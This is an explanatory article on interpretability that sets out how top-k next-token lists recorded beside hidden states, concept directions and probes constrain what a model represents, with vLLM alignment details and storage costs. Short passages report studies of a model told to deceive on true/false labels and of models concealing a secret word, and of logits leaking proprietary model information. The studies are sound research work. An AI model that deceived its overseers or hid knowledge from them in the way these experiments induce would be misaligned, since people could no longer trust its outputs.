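# Top-k next-token predictions recorded alongside activations, and what they add to interpreting internal representations

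## Hidden states, concept directions and next-token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes these probabilities in a forward pass through a series of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector of usually several thousand numbers at every token position, called the hidden state, or by many researchers the residual stream activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent, and one standard method measures how far a hidden state points in a direction that stands for a concept, such as fear or refusal. The same forward pass also produces the top-k list, which contains the k most probable next tokens at a position and their log-probabilities. Researchers who keep both records can compare what a hidden state appears to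 contain with what the model was about to write. How useful this comparison is depends on how the forward pass turns tokens into probabilities.

### From a prompt to a ranked list

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a forward pass small enough to do by hand. The model drives a customer-support agent, and the prompt has three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". The vocabulary has four tokens, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands in a real model, and each names an action: lookup_order, escalate_case, ask_clarify and deny_request.

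The model starts by looking up a vector for each prompt token. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them by addition. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Attn_ℓ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions. MLP_ℓ is the output of the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The last hidden state is the original token vector plus the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer.

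Attention lets the state at the last position reflect the whole prompt. In one attention step of the toy example, the attention output at "please" is a weighted sum of one vector from each position, with weights of 0.309 for "refund", 0.440 for "order" and 0.251 for "please" itself. After many such steps, the model can predict the next token from the last position's state alone.

The model normalises its final hidden state before converting it to next-token probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual procedures. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which the Llama 2 models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both remove the effect of the vector's overall length,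 so doubling every entry of the final hidden state gives the same predictions.

The toy example leaves normalisation aside and gives the final state at "please" as h = (1.0, 0.5), two numbers where a real model has thousands. Next comes the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The model takes the inner product of each row with h and adds a bias b (many models have none), which gives each token a raw score, its logit:

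z = W_U h + b

The row for lookup_order is (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

| Token | Row of W_U | Bias | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | (2.0, 1.0) | 0 | 2.50 | 0.637 | −0.451 |
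| escalate_case | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.202 | −1.601 |
| ask_clarify | (0.5, 1.0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.142 | −1.951 |
| deny_request | (−1.0, 0.0) | 0 | −1.00 | 0.019 | −3.951 |

With k = 2, the top-k list is the first two rows, which cover 0.839 of the probability and leave out 0.161. In practice k is often 20, the number that many commercial interfaces expose, according to *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026).

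Only now does a decoder choose a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The list describes the distribution, so it stays the same whichever token the decoder happens to pick. (Top-k sampling, a decoding rule that throws away all but the k likeliest tokens before drawing, shares the name and is something else.)

The model can produce a top-k list at every position, because the unembedding matrix W_U applies to the hidden state at any position. The state at position t yields predictions for the token at t+1. Inside a prompt, the list therefore ranks candidates for the user's next token. The lists predict the model's own reply only from the prompt's last position onwards.

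### Finding a direction for a concept

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, distinguish measurement, which reads a state along the direction, from intervention, which controls the model's behaviour by changing the state along it. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list concepts that models seem to store along curves or across several subspaces.

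The usual recipe for a direction needs two collections of text, one with the concept and one without. A researcher runs both through the model, picks a layer, averages the hidden states within each collection, and subtracts:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector, the form that *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) uses. The subtraction isolates the concept only if everything else about the texts is about the same, on average, in both collections. If the frightened passages are also shorter, or more often in the first person, the direction partly reflects those differences too.

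Researchers also have to choose which states to average. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, averaged over most of the positions in short stories. For judgements with two possible answers, such as whether an argument is valid, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the state at the last token before the model's answer. It sorts the examples by the model's answer rather than the correct one, so the resulting direction represents the model's judgement of validity, which can differ a good deal from actual validity.

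Given a direction, the projection of a hidden state is its inner product with the unit vector. Most researchers subtract a mean first, and *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) gives the reason: hidden states do not centre on zero, and a large component common to all words would otherwise swamp the part that differs between them. With centring, the projection is

a = v̂ · (h − μ)

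where v̂ is the unit vector and μ the mean state. This is one number from a vector of thousands, and it can cover little of what varies in the state. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction for truth accounted for 7.5 percent of the variance in the hidden states of one layer, averaged over tasks. A single other direction, chosen at right angles to it for maximum variance, accounted for 27 percent.

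### What each record leaves out

The toy model can hold a concept direction as well. Suppose that over many conversations its average state is (0.8, 0.9) when the customer is annoyed and (0.2, 0.1) when not. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length one. The state from the example, (1.0, 0.5), has a projection of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. (Centring would take the same amount off every projection and change no comparison.) Here it is beside two other states the model might reach, with the predictions that the same W_U gives for each:

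| Final hidden state | Projection on "annoyed" | Most probable token | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | lookup_order, 0.637 | escalate_case, 0.202 |
| (−0.2, 1.4) | 1.0 | ask_clarify, 0.389 | lookup_order, 0.288 |
| (1.6, −1.2) | 0.0 | lookup_order, 0.656 | escalate_case, 0.267 |

The upper two states have the same projection onto the annoyance direction, but the model would do different things in each. The bottom state has a projection of zero, yet its top two tokens match those of the first state, at similar probabilities. A projection measures something present in the state but doesn't show what the model will do with it. The top-k list shows what the model is about to write, though states with quite different contents can produce the same list.

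Real models have many more than two dimensions, so this can happen much more easily in them. Researchers also tend to take concept directions from the middle layers, so several more layers separate the projection from the top-k list.

Much of the information in a hidden state has no bearing on the next token. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed vision-language models pictures of coloured shapes and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Simple classifiers could recover the colours and the number of the other objects in the scene from the hidden states with nearly perfect accuracy, even though the models only had to produce one word.

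*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines models that each conceal a secret word, such as "moon", using a technique that describes hidden states in sentences. When the states came from the part of the prompt that all the models shared, between 12 and 25 percent of the sentences named the model's own word, depending on the base model, and under 3 percent named another model's word. At these positions the model was still reading the user's question and had given no hint of its word. A top-k list from the same positions would have ranked continuations of the question.

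### Decodable and used

Information is decodable from a hidden state if a researcher can fit a simple function that recovers it. The model uses the information if changing it in the state would change the output. Decodability is much easier to establish, because it takes only labelled examples and a classifier, commonly a linear one called a probe. A projection with a cut-off value is such a classifier, so it has the same limits as a probe. Barez and colleagues consider a successful probe good evidence that a state encodes a property and a good source of hypotheses, but not evidence by itself that the model relies on the property. Later layers may never use the property, or the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the concept in the labelled texts.

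Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, designed prompts to induce a gap between what a model's hidden state encodes and what the model answers. The prompts set one variable to a word such as "apple", set a second to another word such as "banana" after some filler text, and asked for the first. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered with the wrong word, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, against about 2 percent by chance. They define available information as the mutual information between the correct value and the hidden state, and used information as the mutual information between the correct value and the model's answer. If a probe's output carries more information about the correct value than the answer does, some of the available information went unused. This definition of "used" is narrow because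 it counts only information that appears in the answer, but it is the one that a top-k list bears on most directly.

A harder test is to change the hidden state and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a truth probe and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had to label statements True or False under an instruction to deceive. They broke the model's hidden states into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They ranked the components by how strongly the probe weighted them, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between True and False was to them. The top of the two rankings overlapped by only 11 to 14 percent. Removing components near the top of both rankings flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers,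 depending on how many were removed. Removing components that only the probe favoured flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When they chose the components on half of the data and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12 percent against 8.5, so the first figures overstate the difference between the two sets. The order was the same in every repetition.

One reason for the gap is that the later layers respond to very little of the state. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) calculated how strongly small changes in each direction would alter the output probabilities in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a given context, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 percent of the available dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. A direction can lie mostly outside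 that set and still separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Shafran and Geva showed this by confining probes to the sensitive directions. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, while steering (adding the direction to the state to bring out the concept in the text) improved by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model.

Sensitivity and decodability can also change differently during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked twelve linguistic properties through 19 saved stages of two small models. At each stage they measured both how well a probe could read a property and what share of the next-token error's sensitivity lay along the probe's directions. Probes mostly kept improving. For parts of speech, that share peaked early and then declined, though not to zero.

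A hidden state can also influence a model's output when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the states at the objects' positions changed the count, even though probes could recover little about it there. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from those positions, but swapping the states did not change it. A weak projection is therefore poor evidence that a state has no influence.

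A top-k list gives limited evidence about whether a model uses a concept, because it covers only the next token. A model may hold a concept at one position and use it several words later. When Shafran and Geva tracked how a change in the hidden state affected later predictions, the effect kept accumulating for most concepts until about nine positions later. A list from the original position would have covered only the first of those predictions.

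## What is recorded at each position, and how the two records are aligned

A log that joins the two records needs one row for each position and layer. Suppose a model reads "The dog barked, and Anna began to back away." The row below is for the word "to", at position 7, counting from 0. For illustration, its numbers are invented and its top-k list has only three tokens.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
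| Text and position | text 12, position 7 |
| Token read | "to" |
| Layer | 16 |
| Hidden state, or only its projections | fear 2.41, anger −0.30 (in place of 4,096 numbers) |
| Top-k list, with log-probabilities | "run" −0.92, "cry" −1.71, "scream" −2.53 |
| Token that actually came next | "back", −3.91, rank 6 |

Storing only projections saves a lot of space, but trying a new direction later means running the model again. Token ids, the numbers that stand for tokens in the vocabulary, are also worth keeping, because tokenizing the text again can produce different tokens.

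The top-k list depends on the position but not on the layer, so it's simpler to keep one table of lists and another of hidden states than to repeat the list in every layer's row. Serving software, which runs models for many users at once, tends to produce the two records separately. The widely used open-source program vLLM writes the hidden states to a file with one block per token, together with the token ids, as described in its *Hidden State Extraction*. It returns the log-probabilities with the model's reply. Each entry in the returned list has a token id, a log-probability, a rank and the token's text. vLLM also adds the token that actually came next if it is outside the top k, so a request for 20 entries can return 21. In the example, "back" would be the extra one.

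### The shift by one position

A researcher joining the two records has to know which state produced which list. The state at position t predicts the token at t+1, but some software stores the list at t+1, which puts the two records one position apart.

vLLM's prompt_logprobs setting, which returns a list for each token of the prompt, works this way. The code in which vLLM creates these lists starts by adding an empty entry, because no earlier state exists to predict the first token. Entry 1 holds the predictions for token 1, which the model made from state 0. A printed example in FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, the documentation of a chip company that uses the same format, confirms this. Position 0 has no list, and the list at position 1 includes the actual token at position 1, "system", at rank 8,063.

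| Position | Token read | What the state here predicts | What the prompt_logprobs entry here predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "The" | "dog" | nothing (empty) |
| 6 | "began" | "to" | "began" |
| 7 | "to" | "back" | "to" |
| 8 | "back" | "away" | "back" |

The list that comes from state t is therefore entry t+1. Lists for generated tokens have no empty first entry. If the prompt has P tokens, the first generated token's list comes from the state at position P−1, the second from the state at P, and so on.

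Forgetting the shift causes no error message, and it may even make the results look better than they should. Suppose the text contains the word "terrified". The state at that token probably has a high projection on fear. The list stored at the same index holds the predictions made one token earlier, which may well include "terrified" if the story is frightening. The unshifted records then appear to agree, although the model made the prediction before it processed the word.

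vLLM's newer prompt_logprob_token_ids option needs no shift. A researcher supplies the tokens to score, and row i of the output contains their scores as predictions of token i+1. Alignment in other engines needs to be checked separately. For example, NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* manual page describes a setting that returns the top N log-probabilities "for each prompt token", which could mean predictions of that token or of the one after it.

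The shift also occurs in a dashboard published by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. For each token in a text, the dashboard gives the activation of one model feature and the tokens whose logits that feature raised or lowered most. In the row for a hyphen, the activation is −0.10 and the feature raises the logit of "cs" by 4.2. In the next row, the activation is 0.56, yet the feature lowers "cs" by 1.5. The effect should reverse when the activation changes sign, but it reverses one row late, so the effects in each row come from the previous token's activation. In another passage, the name "Guillaume" is split into the tokens "Gu", "illa" and "ume". In the row for "ume", the feature raises "ume" most, which makes sense only if the effect came from the state at "illa".

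A researcher can determine the alignment in any software by converting the saved final-layer states at a few positions to logits and finding the index where the logged list has the same leading tokens. The conversion has to include the final normalisation, because vLLM saves last-layer states without applying it.

### Fixed text and generated text

A researcher can make the log while the model generates text, or run the model once over a text that already exists. Both methods give the same states for the same tokens, apart from rounding, because attention in these models only reaches backwards and later tokens can't change the state at an earlier position. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which studies whether reasoning models decide to use a tool before they finish reasoning, relies on this. It collects the models' reasoning with vLLM, then runs each complete text through the model in one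 pass and saves the states at selected points, from just before the first reasoning token to the last.

The second pass has to reproduce the conditions of the first. If a researcher steered the model while it wrote, a pass over the finished text without steering gives the states of the unsteered model. The token sequence must also match exactly, because a hidden state is valid only in the context of the tokens before it, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*.

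The routes also cover different positions. By default, vLLM saves hidden states only for the prompt, although an option adds the generated tokens. Submitting the finished text as a new prompt requires an extra pass but gives a state at every position, including the last token, which the model doesn't need to process during generation if it stops there. vLLM normally reuses earlier computation when prompts share an opening, but it recomputes the whole prompt when a request asks for prompt log-probabilities.

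The "next token" field also means different things in generated and fixed text. In generated text, the model sampled the token from its own distribution, so it is usually near the top of the list. In a fixed text, somebody else may have written the token, which is how "system" could be at rank 8,063 in the FuriosaAI example. A log should therefore record which tokens the model generated.

### Settings that change the numbers

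Two logs of the same text can give different probabilities for the same token. The first thing to check is whether the software recorded them before or after applying the sampling settings. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, and values below one concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. In the customer-support example, lookup_order had a probability of 0.637, which rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5. If the decoder instead keeps only the two most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities, the probability rises to 0.760.

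By default, vLLM now returns log-probabilities from before any of these adjustments, and the logprobs-mode setting switches to the adjusted ones. The earlier version of its engine behaved differently, so old logs may not be comparable with new ones. The unadjusted values suit comparison with hidden states because they depend only on the state and the model's weights, while the adjusted values give the probabilities the decoder used.

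Some logging tools also rescale the list. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, apply the softmax to the top k logits only. This keeps the tokens in the same order, but their probabilities always add up to one, however much of the full distribution the list leaves out. A recorded value of 0.760 might correspond to a probability of 0.637 in the full distribution at one position and 0.2 at another, so these values aren't comparable across positions.

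Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, has a further step after the unembedding matrix. It limits the logits with a soft cap:

z′ = c · tanh(z / c)

Here c is the cap. With a cap of 30, a logit of 25 becomes 20.5 and a logit of 20 becomes 17.5. The gap between them shrinks from 5 to 3, so the first token goes from about 148 times as likely as the second to about 20 times as likely. The cap never changes the order of the logits, so a researcher who recomputes probabilities from Gemma 2's hidden states without it will rank the tokens correctly but get the wrong probabilities. vLLM applies the cap after multiplying by the matrix, then multiplies by a scaling factor if the model has one.

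Rounding matters most when the model is confident. In FuriosaAI's example output, three different tokens have a log-probability of exactly −0.003914, which is a probability of 255/256. The top tokens at the other three positions also have probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/256. The common 2-byte number format bfloat16 has steps of 1/256 between one half and one, so the software probably rounded the probabilities before taking their logarithms. This rounding gives probabilities of 99.5 and 99.7 percent the same recorded value. By default, vLLM calculates logits in the same number format as the rest of the model, but it has an option to use 4-byte numbers for them.

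The length of the list can also be set. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, the default maximum is 20, and longer lists slow generation. A researcher interested in particular words can instead use vLLM's logprob_token_ids setting, which returns the log-probabilities of up to 128 chosen tokens, wherever they rank. To study fear, for example, the researcher might choose "afraid", "scared" and "terrified".

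### How much space the records take

The table gives the storage needed for a million positions from a model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Each top-k entry takes 8 bytes, 4 for the token id and 4 for the log-probability, and all other numbers take 2 bytes each.

| Record | Bytes per position | Size for a million positions |
|---|---|---|
| Top-20 list | 160 | 160 MB |
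| Projections onto 10 directions at all 32 layers | 640 | 640 MB |
| Hidden states of one layer | 8,192 | 8.2 GB |
| Logits of the whole vocabulary | 256,512 | 257 GB |
| Hidden states of all 32 layers | 262,144 | 262 GB |

The top-20 list is about 50 times smaller than the states of a single layer, so including it in an activation log adds almost no storage. Storing every logit is rarely sensible, because a researcher can recompute them all from the final layer's states (8.2 GB) using the normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

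The same arithmetic applies to short texts. Schmitt-Ulms gives 268 MB for four layers of a single 8,000-token sequence, which is too much to send back in an ordinary reply, so vLLM writes the states to a file. For a whole project, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) estimates that saving every layer of two mid-sized models at two positions per prompt would take at most 1.57 TB, so its experiments extracted the states in stages. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports about 3 TB of stored data, most of it hidden states and measurements along their paths. Saving the states while the models wrote slowed generation substantially, and the local runs took between several weeks and several months.

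### Tools and their speeds

Much of the delay comes from copying large vectors off the graphics processor at every step, and several recent tools try to reduce it. One is *vllm-lens*, a plug-in published by the UK AI Security Institute that saves and modifies hidden states while vLLM serves requests. Its developers timed 1,000 completions from a 30-billion-parameter model, saving one layer's hidden state at every token. The plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as the standard Transformers library and 44.8 times as fast as the interpretability library TransformerLens, but about 20 percent slower than vLLM with no logging. The developers had tuned the plug-in on the same computers, and they expected a forthcoming version of nnsight, a rival tool, to match its speed on one processor.

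Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar plug-in from IBM in *vLLM Hook v1*. A configuration file lists the layers and positions to capture, a worker saves the states while the model runs, and an analyser computes a score from them afterwards. The paper calls the slowdown in generation small but gives no figure. According to the plug-in's project page, the delay doesn't grow with the length of the prompt when the tool saves only the last token's state.

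Desai and colleagues designed their system for models that need several graphics processors. At each step it saves only the newest token's state from each layer, and it converts the states to ranked lists after the text is finished. It produced 20 to 25 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B, up to 41 times the 0.6 of the older program they compared it with. The older program repeats the forward pass for every layer, so this gain is weak evidence of how the system would compare with the vLLM plug-ins. The system ran at about 20 tokens a second on the 70-billion-parameter version. The paper's summary reports speeds of up to 100 tokens a second, but the fastest model in its detailed timings reached about 28.

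Each layer in this system has its own ranked list of tokens, and a heatmap shows the three most likely tokens in each cell. In an example from the 70-billion-parameter model, the last layers give "United" almost all the probability, while the early layers show mostly scattered tokens and punctuation.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes DMI-Lib, which stages the data in memory and exports it in the background, with a measured slowdown of under 7 percent. DMI-Lib also comes closest to recording activations and predictions together. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the tool's own developers, it saves the final logits and token ids along with the hidden states, both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes. On the small model Qwen3-4B, its fullest setting saves about 13 times as much data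 per token as vLLM's built-in extraction. A researcher who needs only projections and a top-20 list would have to discard most of that data.

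## How much a top-k list reveals about the final hidden state

A researcher who has the unembedding matrix W_U can work out which final hidden states could have produced a given top-k list. A list of 20 tokens rules out many states but leaves most of the hidden state's dimensions undetermined.

### Equations and inequalities

The sum in the softmax is the same for every token, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one token's log-probability from another's. This leaves the difference between the two logits:

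log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j)

Here w_i and w_j are the two tokens' rows of W_U, b_i and b_j are their biases, and h is the normalised final state. The log contains the left side and the model's weights include the rows and biases, so h is the only unknown. A list of k tokens gives k − 1 of these linear equations, because the differences from the first token determine all the other differences.

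In the customer-support example, the top-2 list has lookup_order at −0.451 and escalate_case at −1.601. The difference is 1.15, the rows differ by (1.0, 0.5) and the biases by −0.1, so

1.0 × h₁ + 0.5 × h₂ = 1.25

The true state, (1.0, 0.5), satisfies this equation, but so does every other point on the same line, such as (0.75, 1.0). The list rules out that point, because ask_clarify would have a logit of 1.375 there and escalate_case only 1.35, so ask_clarify would have taken second place. Every unlisted token gives an inequality, because its logit can't be higher than that of the last listed token. In the example, the inequalities cut the line off at one end, so the projection on "annoyed" must be below 1.23 but has no lower limit. Its true value is 1.0.

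The list also gives the total probability of the unlisted tokens, 0.161. This provides another equation, which is nonlinear because it involves a sum of exponentials. With only two dimensions to determine, this equation is enough to recover the state exactly.

In a real model, the hidden state might have 4,096 dimensions and the vocabulary 128,256 tokens. A top-20 list then gives 19 linear equations, which leave 4,077 dimensions undetermined. The total probability of the unlisted tokens can determine at most one more. Each of the 128,236 unlisted tokens also gives one inequality. These inequalities limit the possible states but don't determine the exact one.

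The equations need log-probabilities from before any sampling adjustments. If the software divided the logits by a temperature T, the researcher has to multiply the differences between log-probabilities by T first. In Gemma 2, the soft cap applies a nonlinear function to each logit before the softmax, so the differences aren't linear in the final hidden state. Undoing the cap requires the logits, which a list of log-probabilities doesn't include.

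Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, used the inequalities to test whether a given unembedding matrix could produce a given ranking. They ran a linear program to search for a hidden state that would put the top k tokens in the right order and above all the others. In one test, they took a ranking from Olmo 3 8B, an open model, and the unembedding matrix from its instruction-tuned version. The search kept finding such states until k reached 2,481. This test covered only one ranking and two closely related models, but it suggests that the order of 20 tokens rules out little.

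### Which directions the list constrains

A list determines the hidden state's projection onto a concept direction only if that direction is a linear combination of the differences between the listed tokens' unembedding rows. A list of 20 tokens gives 19 independent differences, so a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have, on average, 19/4,096 of its squared length within their span, or about 0.5 percent. The listed tokens also change between positions, so the list constrains different directions at each one.

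Neither concept directions nor the differences between likely tokens are random. The unembedding matrix amplifies some directions of the state much more than others, and a singular value decomposition ranks them by how much. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the 5 percent of directions that the matrix amplifies least, in ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu replaced each final state's component in these directions with an average taken from other texts. Compared with random changes of the same length, this changed the logits less but the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

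This is because the least amplified directions separate the few most likely tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely, and a small change in the difference between their logits can reverse their order, while a much larger change that raises both logits equally cannot. Xu took the difference between the W_U rows of the two most probable tokens and found that several times 5 percent of its squared length lay in the least amplified directions. For two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the share was well below 5 percent.

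A top-k list therefore reveals more about these directions than their small effect on the logits would suggest. But the total change in the prediction was larger than for random changes in only 47 to 68 percent of texts, depending on the model, and a minority of texts accounted for most of the increase in prediction error.

### A concept that moves only the unlisted tokens

A top-k list can also place no constraint on the final state's projection onto a direction. For example, a model with three-dimensional states, four tokens, no biases and no normalisation might have the final state (2, 1, 0) and the concept direction (0, 0, 1) for fear. The projection on fear is then zero. Adding three times the direction changes the state to (2, 1, 3) and the projection to 3.

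| Token | Row of W_U | Logit at (2, 1, 0) | Probability | Logit at (2, 1, 3) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 0.634 | 4.0 | 0.586 |
| calm | (1, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 0.233 | 3.0 | 0.216 |
| and | (1.2, 0, 0) | 2.4 | 0.128 | 2.4 | 0.118 |
| panic | (0, −1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.004 | 2.0 | 0.079 |

The probability of "panic" rises from 0.4 to 7.9 percent, but it is still in fourth place. A top-3 list has the same tokens in the same order before and after the change, and "the" is still e (about 2.7) times as likely as "calm". All three listed log-probabilities fall by 0.078.

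The list gives two linear equations, h₁ − h₂ = 1 and h₂ − 0.2h₁ = 0.6. Their solution, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, is correct for both states. The third number in the state, the projection on fear, doesn't appear in either equation. However, the logit of "panic" has to stay below the 2.4 of "and", so the projection can be anything up to 3.4.

The change shows up only in the total probability of the unlisted tokens, which rises from 0.4 to 7.9 percent. If "panic" were the only unlisted token, a researcher could work out that its probability had risen. But in a real vocabulary, more than 100,000 unlisted tokens share that total, so the same increase could come from "panic" or from small rises in thousands of unrelated words.

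Rescaling the list so that its probabilities add up to one removes even this trace, and both states then give 0.637, 0.234 and 0.129. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes the same problem in a method for training lenses, which convert the hidden states of middle layers to predictions. If the training compares only rescaled top-k lists, the lens learns the relative probabilities of the listed tokens, and the training ignores the probability outside them. The effect can be small when the list is long. With 256 tokens on the small model GPT-2, the divergence between the final-layer lens and the model's own predictions was 0.054, compared with 0.043 for training on the whole vocabulary.

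A better remedy for a short list is to log the tokens relevant to the concept, whatever their rank, as vLLM's logprob_token_ids setting allows. In the toy example, the log-probability of "panic" minus that of "the" is −5 before the change and −2 after it. The rows of the two tokens differ by (−2, −1, 1), so −2h₁ − h₂ + h₃ equals −5 before the change and −2 after it. The list already gives h₁ and h₂, so h₃, the exact projection, is 0 before the change and 3 after it. One extra token is enough here because the list left only one dimension of the toy state undetermined. In a real model, each added token still gives one equation, and the researcher can choose tokens whose rows point along the concept direction.

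### How many log-probabilities recover the whole state

Adding tokens to the list eventually determines the final hidden state completely, because the logits have far fewer degrees of freedom than there are tokens. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) make this argument in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. W_U has one column for each of the d numbers in the hidden state, so its rank is at most d and every logit vector it produces lies in a d-dimensional subspace, however large the vocabulary. The softmax discards only a shift shared by all the logits, so the probabilities have no more degrees of freedom than the logits, and enough known values determine the rest.

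Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, state the result as a theorem. Choose one reference token and any d others, and subtract the reference token's log-probability from each of the others. The d differences are a linear function of the state:

log p_i − log p_ref = (w_i − w_ref) · h, for i = 1, …, d

Without biases, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the dot product of the final hidden state h and the difference between the tokens' unembedding rows. If h has d numbers and the d row differences are linearly independent, d + 1 log-probabilities are enough to solve for h. A state of 4,096 numbers therefore requires 4,097 log-probabilities, about 200 times as many as a top-20 list contains. Linear independence matters in practice because some tokens have rows that are nearly linearly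 dependent. Nazir and colleagues got better results with d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first d in the vocabulary.

Someone without the model's weights doesn't know the rows and can recover the state only up to an unknown linear map. That preserves everything a linear probe could use, because a linear function of the mapped state is also a linear function of the original, but it doesn't preserve a concept direction's coordinates. According to *All or None* (2024), earlier work had shown that if two different models give the same next-token probabilities, their states are equal up to an invertible linear map, provided the states are the same size and varied enough to span the whole space. Two such models could therefore give different projections on the same numerical direction.

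Even a complete set of log-probabilities can't fully determine the last layer's output, because the final normalisation removes the state's length. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes this as moving every state to the surface of a sphere. vLLM saves the state before normalisation, so a projection computed from the saved state depends on the lost length. The log-probabilities give that projection only up to an unknown positive factor, which changes from position to position.

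Because 4,096 numbers determine all 128,256 logits, the full set is redundant, but the evidence suggests that the entries of a short list are not. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a model with a hidden state of only two numbers can give the correct top token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this to longer lists, showing that even a randomly chosen unembedding matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens at once. The listed log-probabilities can therefore vary almost independently, so each one gives information about the state that the others don't.

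The limit on the rank doesn't seem to matter much on real text either. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted which tokens followed about 84,000 strings in a training corpus and fitted the resulting distributions with logits of rank 2,560. These logits matched the distributions far more closely than the predictions of any trained model in the comparison did, including models with larger hidden states. Izzo notes that the models had to fit vastly more contexts, so the limit might matter more over a whole corpus.

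### What the list adds to stored activations

If a log contains the final hidden state at a position, the top-k list adds nothing in principle, because a researcher with the weights can recompute the list from the state.

A top-k list adds a good deal to a log that contains only projections. Ten projections leave the log-probabilities in a top-20 list almost entirely undetermined. Final-layer projections and a list from the same position are partial measurements of the same hidden state, and together they constrain it more than either does alone.

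A single hidden state from a middle layer, such as layer 16, doesn't determine the top-k list at its position, because later attention blocks also read the states at earlier positions. The layer-16 states at every position up to that point do determine the list, but the researcher would have to run the remaining layers to compute it. A logged list gives the result without rerunning those layers.

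That record can reveal the effects of things that are hard to see in the middle-layer state. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied what they call the dark space, the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These are nearly the same directions as in Xu's experiments, but they changed them in the middle layers. They shuffled the dark component of the hidden states between positions in layers 20 to 23 and left the rest of each state unchanged, except to restore its length.

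They then gave the models passages containing a false fact and compared the loss on the passage's answer with the loss on the answer from memory. Shuffling the dark component reduced how often Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer from 88 to 22 percent of cases on one dataset. Shuffling a different set of directions, chosen to do the same damage to ordinary prediction, reduced it only to 81 percent. On factual questions without a passage, shuffling the dark component lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the preference for the passage fell from 83 to 65 percent.

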